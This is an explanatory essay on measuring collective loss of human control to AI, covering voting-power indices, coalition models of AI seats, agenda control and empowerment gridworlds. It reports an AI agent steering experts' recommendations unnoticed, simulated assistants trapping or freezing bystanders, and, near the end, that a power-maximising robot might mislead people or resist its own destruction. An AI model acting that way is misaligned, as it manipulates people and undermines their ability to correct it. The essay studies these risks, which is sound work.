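# Measuring collective loss of control while individual choice grows

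## How can people lose control together while each has more choice?

People lose control collectively when they can no longer decide together how the institutions and infrastructure they depend on should work. This can happen even as each person gains options. Economists and political philosophers have written about this pattern since at least the 1960s. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers started writing about it more recently, because some of them expect many small, sensible decisions to replace people with machines to add up to a lasting loss of human influence. Such a loss would be hard to detect because nobody can directly observe how much say a society's members have over its rules, whereas a person can count their own options.

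A railway in upstate New York is a simple case. In the 1950s a traveller could get to Ithaca by train, car, bus or plane. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it ran in all weather and was the most reliable way to get there. Many people still travelled another way when they could. The line did not earn enough to keep going, and the railway shut it in May 1959. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) describes the commuters' dismay. They had more ways to travel than people with only a train, but each could decide only whether to buy a ticket for a given trip, and had no say in whether the train ran.

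### What it means for a group to be in control

Individual choice is the range of options a person can take up alone, given what everyone else does. The Ithaca traveller who owned a car had more individual choice than the neighbour without one. Collective control is a group's ability to set shared goals, revise them and reliably achieve them through its institutions. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles through which people decide or act together, such as a parliament, a court, a company or a market. Infrastructure is the shared equipment and services that other activities depend on, such as railway track, power lines and now also payment networks and the software through which people find work or read the news. Whoever sets the rules for infrastructure decides much of what individuals can choose from.

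The definition of collective control adapts one from *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which argues that people who write about losing control to AI seldom explain what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines it as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, where each goal must be plausibly within reach and must not be something that would happen anyway. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or any one of several such states. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will come whatever anyone does. Someone who wins a lottery without cheating was not in control either, because nobody can reliably win a lottery. The paper also gives the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so goes hungry after a great harvest, to show that power over particular things, such as fields or AI systems, may still not get people what they want.

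Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals an "entity" and whatever the entity uses to reach them a "system". An entity can be a person, a company, or a much looser group. One of their examples is Nicolas Bourbaki, a collective of mathematicians who published under that name from the 1930s and set out to restate modern mathematics rigorously. A country can be both an entity and a system at once. The United States set the goal of a moon landing and used up to 400,000 of its own people to achieve it.

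To be in control, on Chin and colleagues' account, an entity has to meet four requirements:

- It can set goals, and drop or replace them when circumstances change.
- It has a working control loop, meaning that it senses what is going on, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again.
- It has what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide enough for the disturbances it will meet. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks this, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. For a democracy the equivalent failing would be elections held too far apart, or no means of removing a dangerous leader between them.
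- The goals of its parts fit the goals of the whole, as when a delivery firm's drivers are trying to arrive on time.

The Ithaca commuters did not get past the first of these obstacles. Many of them may have wanted the train to stay, but they had no organization that could turn that wish into a shared goal.

Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so nobody can measure whether control is falling without first naming a group and a goal. They also argue that people can lose control without anything else gaining it. Anyone who looks only for a new controller would miss this kind of loss. For example, courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence lose some of their ability to reach sound verdicts, even though no machine is deciding the cases.

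However, Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets the goal determine what counts as "plausible" and "reliable" in their definition, and they treat giving up on a goal as a normal part of being in control. Their example is an applicant who stops looking for a job and claims unemployment benefit instead. By that standard, a town that has given up on trains and now wants only decent roads may count as fully in control of its transport. A group can keep getting what it wants because it has learned to want less, so a fair measurement would have to include the goals it has abandoned and why, which is harder than counting successes.

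Chin and colleagues hold that control comes in degrees and so can decrease, though some writers object that humanity never had control. Control is an ability, and no one can observe an ability directly, so researchers have to use indicators. An indicator is an observable quantity used as evidence of something unobservable, as a doctor uses a temperature reading as evidence of infection.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

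*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power to AI slowly, even if no AI system schemes and each does what its owner asked. Most other accounts describe a sudden event, in which a capable system deceives its makers and then seizes an advantage.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures today give people a fair amount of what they want for two reasons. The first is explicit action, such as voting, striking, boycotting and campaigning. The second, which they think matters more, is that none of these systems can run without human labour and thought. A person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas each have their own reasons to do their jobs, and because the buyer has earned money by doing something other people will pay for. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the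 economy, and workers' pay has taken around 60% of national income for over a century. Governments likewise need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Culture has also depended on people, since a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear along with them.

Cheap machine substitutes would remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, as when a calculator does the arithmetic but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI may come to do both. A firm that insists on close human oversight would then lose business to one that does not. People would stop training for work they expect a machine to get, which would make them easier to replace. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues point to a precedent in rentier states, whose governments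 live largely on outside income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to the people they govern. Explicit means of control would weaken too, since a strike has little force when machines are ready to replace the strikers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can weaken human control over one another as well as protect it. The state can regulate the market and public opinion can restrain the state, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. Fixing the problem in one system can also move it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can then buy what they need, but the government no longer depends on their taxes and they now depend on its payments. This turns an economic problem into a political one, at a time when the state has its own reasons to automate.

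Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or grow richer while their share of influence over the economy, culture and the state shrinks. Elections still take place, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. Crime may well fall and public services improve. The closest present-day parallel they offer is many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, while the cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or they live under laws that no human can follow.

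Relative disempowerment is the harder of the two to detect, because ordinary statistics would show hunger but not a decline in people's say over what the economy is for. It is also the one in which individual choice could keep growing throughout. Output, incomes and the supply of entertainment might all rise.

All of this is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues write throughout about what could or might happen, and they say metrics of human influence still need to be developed. Their argument depends most on the claim that institutions have treated people tolerably because they needed them, which is also the claim with the least evidence. They concede that nobody has seen a society in which that need was absent. Oil states are only a partial test, because their officials and soldiers are still human. Need has also never guaranteed decent treatment, since systems that ran entirely on human labour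 have seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocide. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this record, but argue that dependence on people limited the harm, because a system that failed to support basic human needs would eventually collapse, and that this limit could now disappear. This narrower claim is easier to believe than the claim that institutions were benign because they needed workers.

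### Ten people in a locked room

Is a collective loss anything over and above the losses of individuals? If it is not, then a researcher could measure each person's freedom, add up the results and be done. The philosopher G. A. Cohen devised a case that makes this look doubtful, which Andreas Schmidt (2020) quotes and tries to answer in *Does Collective Unfreedom Matter?*

Cohen imagines ten people in a locked room with one key. Anyone may take the key and leave, but the door opens just wide enough for one person, then shuts and can't be opened again from inside. No one leaves. Each person is therefore free to go, since nothing would stop them, but not all ten can leave. Cohen used the example to answer defenders of capitalism, who sometimes argue that workers are free because any of them can work their way out of the working class. He replied that this might be true of every worker even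 if the class as a whole was not free to leave.

Schmidt compares this room with a second one, where everybody can leave, one after another. If each prisoner is asked whether they can get out, all ten say yes in both rooms. Adding up individual answers therefore gives the same total, although at most one prisoner could ever leave the first room and all ten could leave the second.

Cohen concluded that groups can suffer an unfreedom of their own, which individualists about freedom deny. Ian Carter, a philosopher who works on the measurement of freedom, holds that a group's freedom is the sum of its members' degrees of freedom, and that anything true about collective unfreedom can be restated as limits on what individuals can do. This is more plausible than it first sounds, because Carter counts the sets of options a person could exercise together, weighted by how likely the person is to have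 them. A gunman who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep your money, but not to keep both your money and your life. Carter applies the same method to Cohen's workers, who can leave their class only by giving up a good deal else, and who are less likely to succeed than a wealthy person is to stay wealthy.

A probability weighting would lower each prisoner's score in the locked room, because the exit is available only while the other nine stay. But Cohen stipulated that nobody leaves. If the others are certain to stay, the weighting makes no difference and the puzzle remains.

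Matthew Kramer, another theorist of freedom, looks at the quality of the option. He holds that leaving without trapping anyone is worth more than leaving by trapping nine people, so each prisoner in the first room is less free. Schmidt thinks this explains only half of what is wrong. He imagines a variant in which the other nine are justly convicted felons and you are innocent. Once somebody leaves, the felons who remain will serve exactly the sentences they deserve, but you will be held for life if you are still there. You must wait two hours before you may leave. Leaving then would wrong no one, so Kramer's reason for counting you as less free does not apply. But during those two hours, your chance to leave depends on what the other nine choose to do.

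Schmidt's own answer is based on that dependence. He draws on the republican political theory of Philip Pettit and others, which holds that a person is less free when someone else has uncontrolled power over them, even if the holder never uses it. A slave is unfree, for example, even if the master is kind. Every prisoner in the first room has such power over every other, while nobody in the second room does. Each prisoner is therefore individually less free in the first room, so the sum of their individual freedom is lower there, and collective unfreedom is not needed to explain why.

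A cruder individualist reply is that an option counts only if everyone could take it at once. Schmidt rejects this with John Gray's example of a telephone system. The subscribers cannot all call at the same moment, yet no one thinks the telephone has made them unfree. Other subscribers could block my call only by acting together, which they have little ability to do, and the telephone lets me make many calls I otherwise could not. Schmidt's test handles this case well, and any indicator of lost control should too, because harmless crowding is common in shared systems.

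These positions require different data. On Cohen's view, a researcher has to choose a group and measure something about it as a whole, such as how many members could act on an option together. Choosing the group is difficult because, as Schmidt points out, one person belongs to many, such as a class, perhaps a church, the fans of hip hop and everyone with the same surname, and it is hard to see what rule would pick out the memberships that matter. Carter's approach avoids this problem because all its data concern individuals, but a survey would have to find out which options people can combine and how secure these are, as well as how many they have. Schmidt's approach requires a record of who has the power to remove a person's options, and whether that person, or somebody acting for them, could prevent the removal, stop it once it had begun, or impose a penalty afterwards. This approach seems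 the easiest of the three to turn into questions about actual institutions, such as whether a tenant or a benefits claimant has a right of appeal and how often appeals succeed.

All three agree that counting options alone does not distinguish the two rooms, which is the point that matters for detection. The measurement can therefore proceed without resolving the philosophical dispute.

For the present purpose, the debate is incomplete because the replies concern what the prisoners can do to one another and largely leave out the gaoler who rigged the door. Suppose the ten could meet, vote and have the door rebuilt. They would have the same options this afternoon as before, but their situation would be very different. Collective control is this ability to change the door. It belongs to the group in the sense that no prisoner has it alone, even if an individualist can describe it as each prisoner's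 share in a vote.

### How separate choices close a railway

In his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn used the loss of Ithaca's passenger rail service to explain how people can lose control together through their own choices, without anyone rigging the outcome.

Customers and companies decide on different scales. A traveller decides about one trip, while the railway adds up thousands of trips to decide whether to keep the line or shut it. In Kahn's example, a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with a large outcome X, which is a hundred times x. The same hundred people might not have voted for X if asked, because they never considered it when they chose x. As Futility Closet quotes him, the consumer can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which he chooses.

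No traveller made a mistake, because one person's drive to Ithaca on a fine day had a negligible effect on whether the railway survived, and it made no sense to take the slow train just to support it. But each drive also counted as a small vote against having a train later, cast by people who assumed the train would still be there when the snow came. They valued being able to take the train when they needed it, but did not pay for that option. Kahn later proposed a test in his book *The Economics of Regulation*, in which each resident considers how much they would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. The closure was a market failure to the extent that these pledges exceed what people actually spent on fares.

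Nobody collected the pledges. Kahn consulted only his own feelings, and he was confident of the answer. Dismay at a closure is cheap, and the commuters might have balked at the bill, in which case shutting the line was the right decision and they were merely sorry about it. So the story establishes less than Futility Closet concludes from it, which is that both sides reached an outcome no one preferred. What it does establish is a mechanism. A sum of free and sensible choices can remove an option without anyone having weighed its removal, and the record of those choices cannot reveal whether people wanted that. (Economists have since looked for a similar trap by experiment, among users of social media.)

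The usual remedy is to put the large question to people directly. According to Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, markets offer consumers small decisions and only governments can offer voters the big ones, though special interests and short-sightedness often keep them from doing so. Ithaca's residents could at least in principle have pressed for a subsidy. Replacing a clerk, a supplier's agent or a confidant with an AI system is also a small decision of Kahn's kind, sensible for whoever makes it. Unlike Kahn, however, Kulveit and colleagues forecast that similar decisions would also weaken the state and the public debate through which people could have taken up the large question, making the remedy less effective.

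Unlike a railway closure, a decline in people's ability to prevent or reverse one has no specific date, but three practical indicators offer indirect evidence of it. The first is the share of decisions with an accountable human, meaning a named person who can understand the decision, has the power and time to change it, and answers for it. The second is contestability, which is how far people affected by a decision can get their own case, or the rule behind all such cases, reviewed and changed. The third is exit cost, which is what a person, an organisation or a whole society gives up by leaving a system. It rises when the alternatives have closed for lack of customers.

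## How can a group's control be calculated?

Collective control can be calculated directly only in settings simple enough to list everything the group might do, but the calculation gives the practical indicators something to approximate. Researchers have developed two kinds of calculation. One uses the rules of a vote to count the ways a member, or the whole group, can settle the result. The other measures how much people's actions change what happens next in their surroundings.

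### Power over a vote

Suppose a board has five members with one vote each, and a motion passes when at least three vote for it. Each member can vote yes or no, so the vote can go 32 ways, and the motion passes in 16 of them. A single member changes the result only when exactly two of the other four vote yes. This happens in 6 of the 16 ways those four can vote, so the member's power is 6/16, or 0.375. This measure is named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, but *Voting in the European Union* points out that Lionel Penrose had already defined and applied it in 1946.

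The sociologist James Coleman wanted to describe the group as well as its members. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, a paper that most writers cite in its 1971 version, analysed the power that the rules of a body give it. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, sets out the three measures:

- The group's power to act is the share of all possible votes in which the motion passes.
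- A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing votes that would fail if that member switched from yes to no.
- A member's power to initiate action is the share of failing votes that would pass if that member switched from no to yes.

Under majority rule, the board's power to act is 16/32, and each member's power to prevent and power to initiate are both 6/16. If the board switches to unanimity, only one of the 32 possible combinations of votes passes a proposal, so the board's power to act falls to 1/32. Each member can now block any proposal, so each member's power to prevent rises to 1.

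| Yes votes needed | Group's power to act | Member's power to prevent | Member's power to initiate | Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31/32 | 1/31 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 26/32 | 4/26 | 4/6 | 4/16 |
| 3 | 16/32 | 6/16 | 6/16 | 6/16 |
| 4 | 6/32 | 4/6 | 4/26 | 4/16 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 1/31 | 1/16 |

The last row is a small example of people losing control as a group while each gains something. A member who looked only at their own veto would think the change had given them more power. Whether the group is worse off depends on whether its members like things as they are, because a group that can hardly act can hardly change its situation.

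Coleman's example for the top row is a fire alarm, which any one person can set off. Another is a group of farmers whose land borders a stream. Any one of them can pollute it, but cleaning it up would probably take a majority vote, so each farmer has much more power to pollute the stream than to clean it up.

Coleman also applied the measures to the United Nations Security Council, which originally had eleven members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If an abstention counts as a no, a motion passes in 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes, or 2.8%. After the Council grew to fifteen members with nine votes needed, the figure was 848 of 32,768, or 2.6%. Coleman concluded that the original rules left the Council almost unable to act and that enlarging it made matters slightly worse. Leech's example is the International Monetary Fund, where the voting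 system guarantees the United States a veto over certain important decisions. Its power to prevent those decisions is 1, but its power to initiate them can still be small. The two powers differ only when a body requires something other than a simple majority, which is why *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) uses the two measures only for the election of the president, where the threshold was 60%.

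Many studies rescale the Banzhaf measure so that the members' scores add up to 1, which makes bodies of different sizes easier to compare but hides a collective loss. Each of the five board members scores 1/5 under both majority rule and unanimity, because the scores have to add up to 1 however little the group can do. Coleman was criticizing the Shapley–Shubik index, a measure from game theory that treats power as a member's expected share of a prize. According to Leech, he argued that most collective decisions, such as passing a law, have consequences that members can't bargain over, so there is no prize to divide. If power doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, all members can lose it at the same time.

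Coleman's 1973 paper "Loss of Power" extended the approach to people who act through organisations such as firms, trade unions and churches. Someone who joins an organisation gives up a separate vote in exchange for a say in how it casts its larger block of votes. Coleman calculated the member's new power by multiplying their power inside the organisation by the organisation's power in society.

Suppose nine people decide things by majority, so that each has a power of about 0.27. Three of them then agree to vote as a bloc, choosing their position by majority among themselves. The bloc changes the result in 50 of the 64 ways the other six can vote, and each member changes the bloc's position in half the ways the other two can vote. Each member's power therefore rises to about 0.39. The power of each of the six outsiders falls to about 0.16, although they keep their votes and the voting rule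 hasn't changed.

These figures all assume that each member votes yes or no with equal probability and independently of the others. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested this assumption against American and European elections and rejected it. If it held, increasing the number of voters from ten thousand to a million would cut the chance that one vote decides the result to a tenth of what it was. In the election data, the chance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, so the same increase would cut it to about a hundredth.

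Leech defends the equal probabilities as representing people's rights, not their behaviour. A member may vote either way, and the calculation measures how much control the rule itself gives them. Coleman likewise wrote that his analysis could not predict behaviour, though it was a useful input to such predictions. This defence is good enough for drafting a constitution, but it is less help in finding out whether people have lost control, because they can lose it in practice while the rules stay the same.

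*Voting Power* (2012) gives a more general version of the formula that can account for how people actually vote. The Banzhaf measure becomes the probability that a motion passes if the member votes yes, minus the probability that it passes if the member votes no. For the five-member board, this is 11/16 minus 5/16, which is 6/16 again. The probabilities can come from real voting records, in which one member's vote often depends on another's. But suppose a member always votes the way an AI system recommends, and the recommended side always wins. The motion then passes whenever this member votes yes and fails whenever they vote no, so they score 1, the highest possible score. A member who decided every outcome would also score 1, and voting records alone wouldn't show the difference.

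### When AI systems join the group

Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux, of the American research organisation RAND, have built a model of how AI could erode people's capacity to shape collective outcomes. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, work with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. (The same theory is the basis of *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), which asks how society can exert control over AI.)

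The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers who can settle an outcome if they agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. On a board of five with majority rule, every group of three is a minimal decisive coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions describes which sets of decision-makers can settle things. The size of the minimal coalitions is how many members it takes, and their composition is how many of those members are human. They also describe three pathways by which AI can reduce human control:

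- Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people have a part in decisions.
- AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power of their own.
- Agenda control means that AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

Suppose two of the five people on the board leave and four AI systems join. The board now has three humans and four AI systems, and a majority takes four votes. The power of a single vote falls from 0.375 to 0.3125 (it decides the outcome in 20 of the 64 ways the other six can vote). That drop looks minor, and it would be the same if an all-human board grew from five to seven.

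The coalitions have changed far more. The old board had ten minimal coalitions, all entirely human. The new board has 35, and each includes at least one AI system. The four AI systems form a minimal coalition by themselves, so the three humans together cannot pass anything that all four oppose or block anything that all four support.

If AI systems replace people one seat at a time, the power of a single vote doesn't change at all:

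| Humans | AI systems | Power of each vote | All-human minimal coalitions | All-AI minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.375 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.375 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.375 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.375 | 0 | 10 |

The first replacement removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, though people still hold four of the five seats and probably feel no different. After the second, the humans can outvote the AI systems only if all three agree. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the mix of humans and AI systems over years because no single step looks catastrophic. They also want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human presence for high-stakes decisions, such as those in military applications and critical infrastructure.

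A minimum number of human seats may protect less than it seems to, because the table's figures are calculated as if AI systems vote independently. The Banzhaf measure treats every coalition as equally likely to form. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) relaxes this by giving coalitions different weights depending on how well they hold together. This could matter a lot for AI systems, since two copies of the same model may agree far more often than two people would. If the two AI systems on the board with three humans always vote alike, they are in effect one voter with two votes. That voter's power is 0.75, and each human's falls from 0.375 to 0.25, although people still hold most of the seats. If the four AI systems on the larger board always vote alike, they decide everything and each human's power is zero.

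Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state for this process, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The four identical AI systems would be such a coalition, but so would five humans who have to agree unanimously, because only all five together can settle anything. The end state is therefore alarming only when the coalition's makeup is alarming.

Moon and Boudreaux also treat the end state as irreversible, but counting coalitions cannot establish this. A shareholders' meeting, for example, could dismiss the whole board next week. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives practical reasons to expect permanence. The AI systems would have to decide to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing systems from so many organisations would be costly and complicated. If the argument depends on these obstacles, someone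 has to measure them separately, and Moon and Boudreaux do recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making.

### Who chooses the options?

Agenda control leaves every number in both tables unchanged. Suppose the original five humans are choosing what their town should build, and they disagree as follows:

- Two prefer the pool to the library and the library to the road.
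- Two prefer the library to the road and the road to the pool.
- One prefers the road to the pool and the pool to the library.

In head-to-head votes, the pool beats the library by three to two, the library beats the road by four to one, and the road beats the pool by three to two. Suppose an AI system screens the proposals and puts only two to a vote. The pool wins if the system drops the road, the library wins if it drops the pool, and the road wins if it drops the library. The system has no vote, but it can pick any of the three results. Each member's power is still 6/16, the group's power to act is still 16/32, and every decisive coalition is entirely human.

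The formulas use only a list of members, the weight of each vote and the number of votes required, so they don't take account of which options the members can vote on. Committee chairs and civil servants have always had some power to screen those options, and screening doesn't always change the result. If a majority prefers the library to each alternative, and the library stays on the list, it wins whichever alternatives are removed. But the members can check this only if they know what the system left out. Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" for this reason.

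An adviser can have a similar effect without removing anything. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each specialist analysed a set of data with the help of an AI agent and then recommended a policy. Four choices in the analysis and the final recommendation each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. On the four analytical choices, they chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The options the agent favoured were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right for 61%.

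Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A record of who made the decisions would list 50 humans but not the agent. Herdagdelen and colleagues could detect its influence because they had randomly assigned the agent's leaning and knew what it was.

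These choices had no right answer, and taking reasonable advice on them had little downside. The trial doesn't show that experts would follow an agent into an obvious mistake. But many group decisions are also matters of judgement.

### Influence over surroundings

Most of what shapes people's lives never comes to a vote, so researchers have also looked for a measure that does without one. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin and two colleagues proposed measuring an agent's control by how much its actions affect the future state of its surroundings. They called this empowerment. The calculation uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

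empowerment = uncertainty about the future − uncertainty that remains once the action is known

Empowerment is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Someone who can reliably bring about either of two futures, and is equally likely to choose each, has 1 bit. Four futures give 2 bits, and eight give 3. Unreliability lowers the score, so a two-way switch that produces the chosen outcome nine times out of ten gives about 0.53 bits. Empowerment differs from a count of options, because a person choosing among four doors that all lead to the same room has four options but 0 bits.

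Suppose two people share a building. One can reach two rooms and the other can reach four, so they have 1 bit and 2 bits of control. The first person's robot assistant moves some crates so that its user can reach all four rooms, but it puts the crates down in front of the second person's door. The user now has 2 bits, and the bystander, who can't leave their room, has 0. The total for the two people has fallen from 3 bits to 2, even though the robot has done its job well and a survey of robot owners would find that they had more choice than before.

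Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested how often this happens in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025). They built a set of simple computer simulations called Disempower-Grid. Each has a five-by-five board with walls, movable boxes, and three agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each score a point for reaching a goal square, and then get a new goal elsewhere. Boxes block their way, but the assistant can move the boxes. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to help the user, and counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than it would have been had the assistant acted at random.

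They generated 400 layouts, a hundred for each of four kinds of assistant, and tried two training objectives. Under the first, the assistant maximised the user's empowerment without knowing what the user wanted. Under the second, it inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. These are the shares of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Maximise user's empowerment | Pursue user's inferred goal |
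|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the board | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The largest contrast is in the last row. The assistant pursuing an inferred goal froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant had less reason to stop the bystander, because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. The layouts were the same in both columns, so the differences must come from what the assistant was trying to do. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Under the first objective, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box on the board, perhaps because it had more ways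 to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

In other layouts, the assistant stood on the bystander's goal, or built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In one, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never let it out because doing so would not have helped the user. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander. Compared with having no assistant, though, the bystander may have lost nothing. The rates of disempowerment therefore depend on the baseline, and the same would be true for an institution. A study of a benefits office that had introduced AI, for example, would need to decide whether to compare it with the old office, with a better-run one, or with no office at all.

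The measure is also narrow. Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment by fixing an agent's first move, letting everyone move at random for the next two steps, and recording where the agent ends up. Only the agent's own position counts, so an agent gets no credit for being able to change the walls or persuade the assistant to move. The generated layouts also start with the user boxed in, which gives the assistant something to fix and perhaps more boxes to put in someone else's way. The range of 27% to 96% shows that the effect arises easily in this kind of world, but it doesn't estimate how often real assistants harm bystanders.

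One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which Yang and colleagues tested in a further 110 layouts. An assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached their goals more often, but the user reached theirs significantly less often. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment.

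### Adding up power across people

Simply adding up each person's control would let a large gain for one person outweigh another's total loss. In the building with the crates, if the user had ended up with 4 bits instead of 2, the total would have risen from 3 to 4 even though the bystander was left with none. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) presents an aggregate that prevents this. Heitzig and Potham designed it as a goal for AI systems, but its formulas can also be used to measure a group's control.

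For every goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that the person would attain it by trying, discounted for delay. They square these probabilities, add them up and take the logarithm to base 2. The exponent need not be 2, but they argue that this is a natural choice. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. Squaring gives more weight to reliable options, so two certain options give 1 bit, whereas a choice between two coin tosses, with four outcomes each attainable with probability 1/2, gives 0 bits.

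This measure accounts for human error, so more options can mean less power. Heitzig and Potham model people who are more likely to pick the right action than any particular wrong one, but who make more mistakes as the number of options grows. For a fairly error-prone person (a value of 2 on their rationality scale), six options give about 1.1 bits and twenty give about 0.65. Klyubin's measure would always give a higher value for more options.

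To combine people, they use this formula:

aggregate power = −log₂ (sum over all people of 2^(−ξ × that person's bits))

The number ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how strongly the aggregate penalises inequality. With ξ equal to 1, the two people in the building start with an aggregate of −log₂(1/2 + 1/4), about 0.42 bits. After the robot moves the crates, it falls to −log₂(1/4 + 1), about −0.32 bits. Even if the user gained unlimited power, the aggregate would rise only to 0, still below where it started.

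Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements. For example, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the aggregate, and adding someone with unlimited power must leave it unchanged. They also prove that the formula gives limited protection to a person's last bit, meaning their last choice between two things. If everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to k other people can make up for one person's fall to zero, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ equal to 1, no gain to one other person can make up for the loss, but large enough gains to two others can. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would take a ξ of about 20, and at that level the aggregate depends almost entirely on whoever has least. Heitzig and Potham call ξ a normative parameter, meaning that choosing it is a moral judgement.

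The aggregate also falls as the population grows. One person with 1 bit scores 1, two such people score 0 and four score −1. The aggregate can therefore be used to track a fixed group over time, but not to compare a village with a country.

A more serious difficulty is that one of the requirements makes the aggregate depend only on each individual's power, which leaves out what people can do jointly. If everyone on the five-member board votes at random, one member's vote carries only about 0.10 bits of information about whether the motion passes, so the five scores add up to about half a bit. But the five votes together determine the result completely, which is worth 1 bit. On a board of 101 members, each has less than 0.005 bits. The sum is again about half a bit, although the group still has 1, and the average score is so low that it would barely change if the board lost all its powers.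 Cohen's locked room raised the same problem. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of defining every subgroup's power by the goals it could attain together. They don't develop it, and twenty people already form more than a million subgroups.

An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), reports a small test in a simulated grid. In all five training runs, a robot that tried only to increase a human's power learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way. The test included only one human, so it provides no evidence about sharing power between people. A high score for human power also doesn't rule out manipulation, because Heitzig and Potham expect that such a robot might mislead people about one another's intentions if that helped them coordinate. They expect it might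 also prevent people from destroying it, or end up with more power than they have.

### From gridworlds to institutions

On a grid of 25 squares, a researcher knows every position and possible move and can rerun the same situation with a different assistant, none of which is possible in an institution. Heitzig and Potham assume that a model of the world is available, and they leave tests with human subjects to future work. Calculating empowerment exactly is infeasible in complex settings, but approximations exist.

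Someone must also decide which futures count as different, and more computing power wouldn't settle that. On the grid, these futures are the squares where an agent might end up. For a benefits claimant, they might be just "paid" and "not paid", or they might include how much, how soon and after how many phone calls. Each finer distinction can add bits, so two honest researchers could report different levels of control for the same benefits office. Comparing the office with itself over time, using the same list of outcomes, partly avoids this problem.

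Yang and colleagues' bystander also never responds to what happens to it. People complain, sue, organise, vote or leave, and these responses make up a large part of collective control. A loss that would be permanent on the grid might last a week in a town with a working complaints procedure.

Coalition counts are easier to apply to real institutions, because boards, courts and parliaments have written voting rules. Anyone with the statutes and a list of members could fill in the tables above. But an AI system that drafts the options or recommends an answer usually has no seat, so the count would leave it out however much the members relied on it. In an interview with RAND, Boudreaux suggests also looking at practice, such as how often people override a recommendation and how much time they have to decide. He and his colleagues are developing agency audits along these lines.

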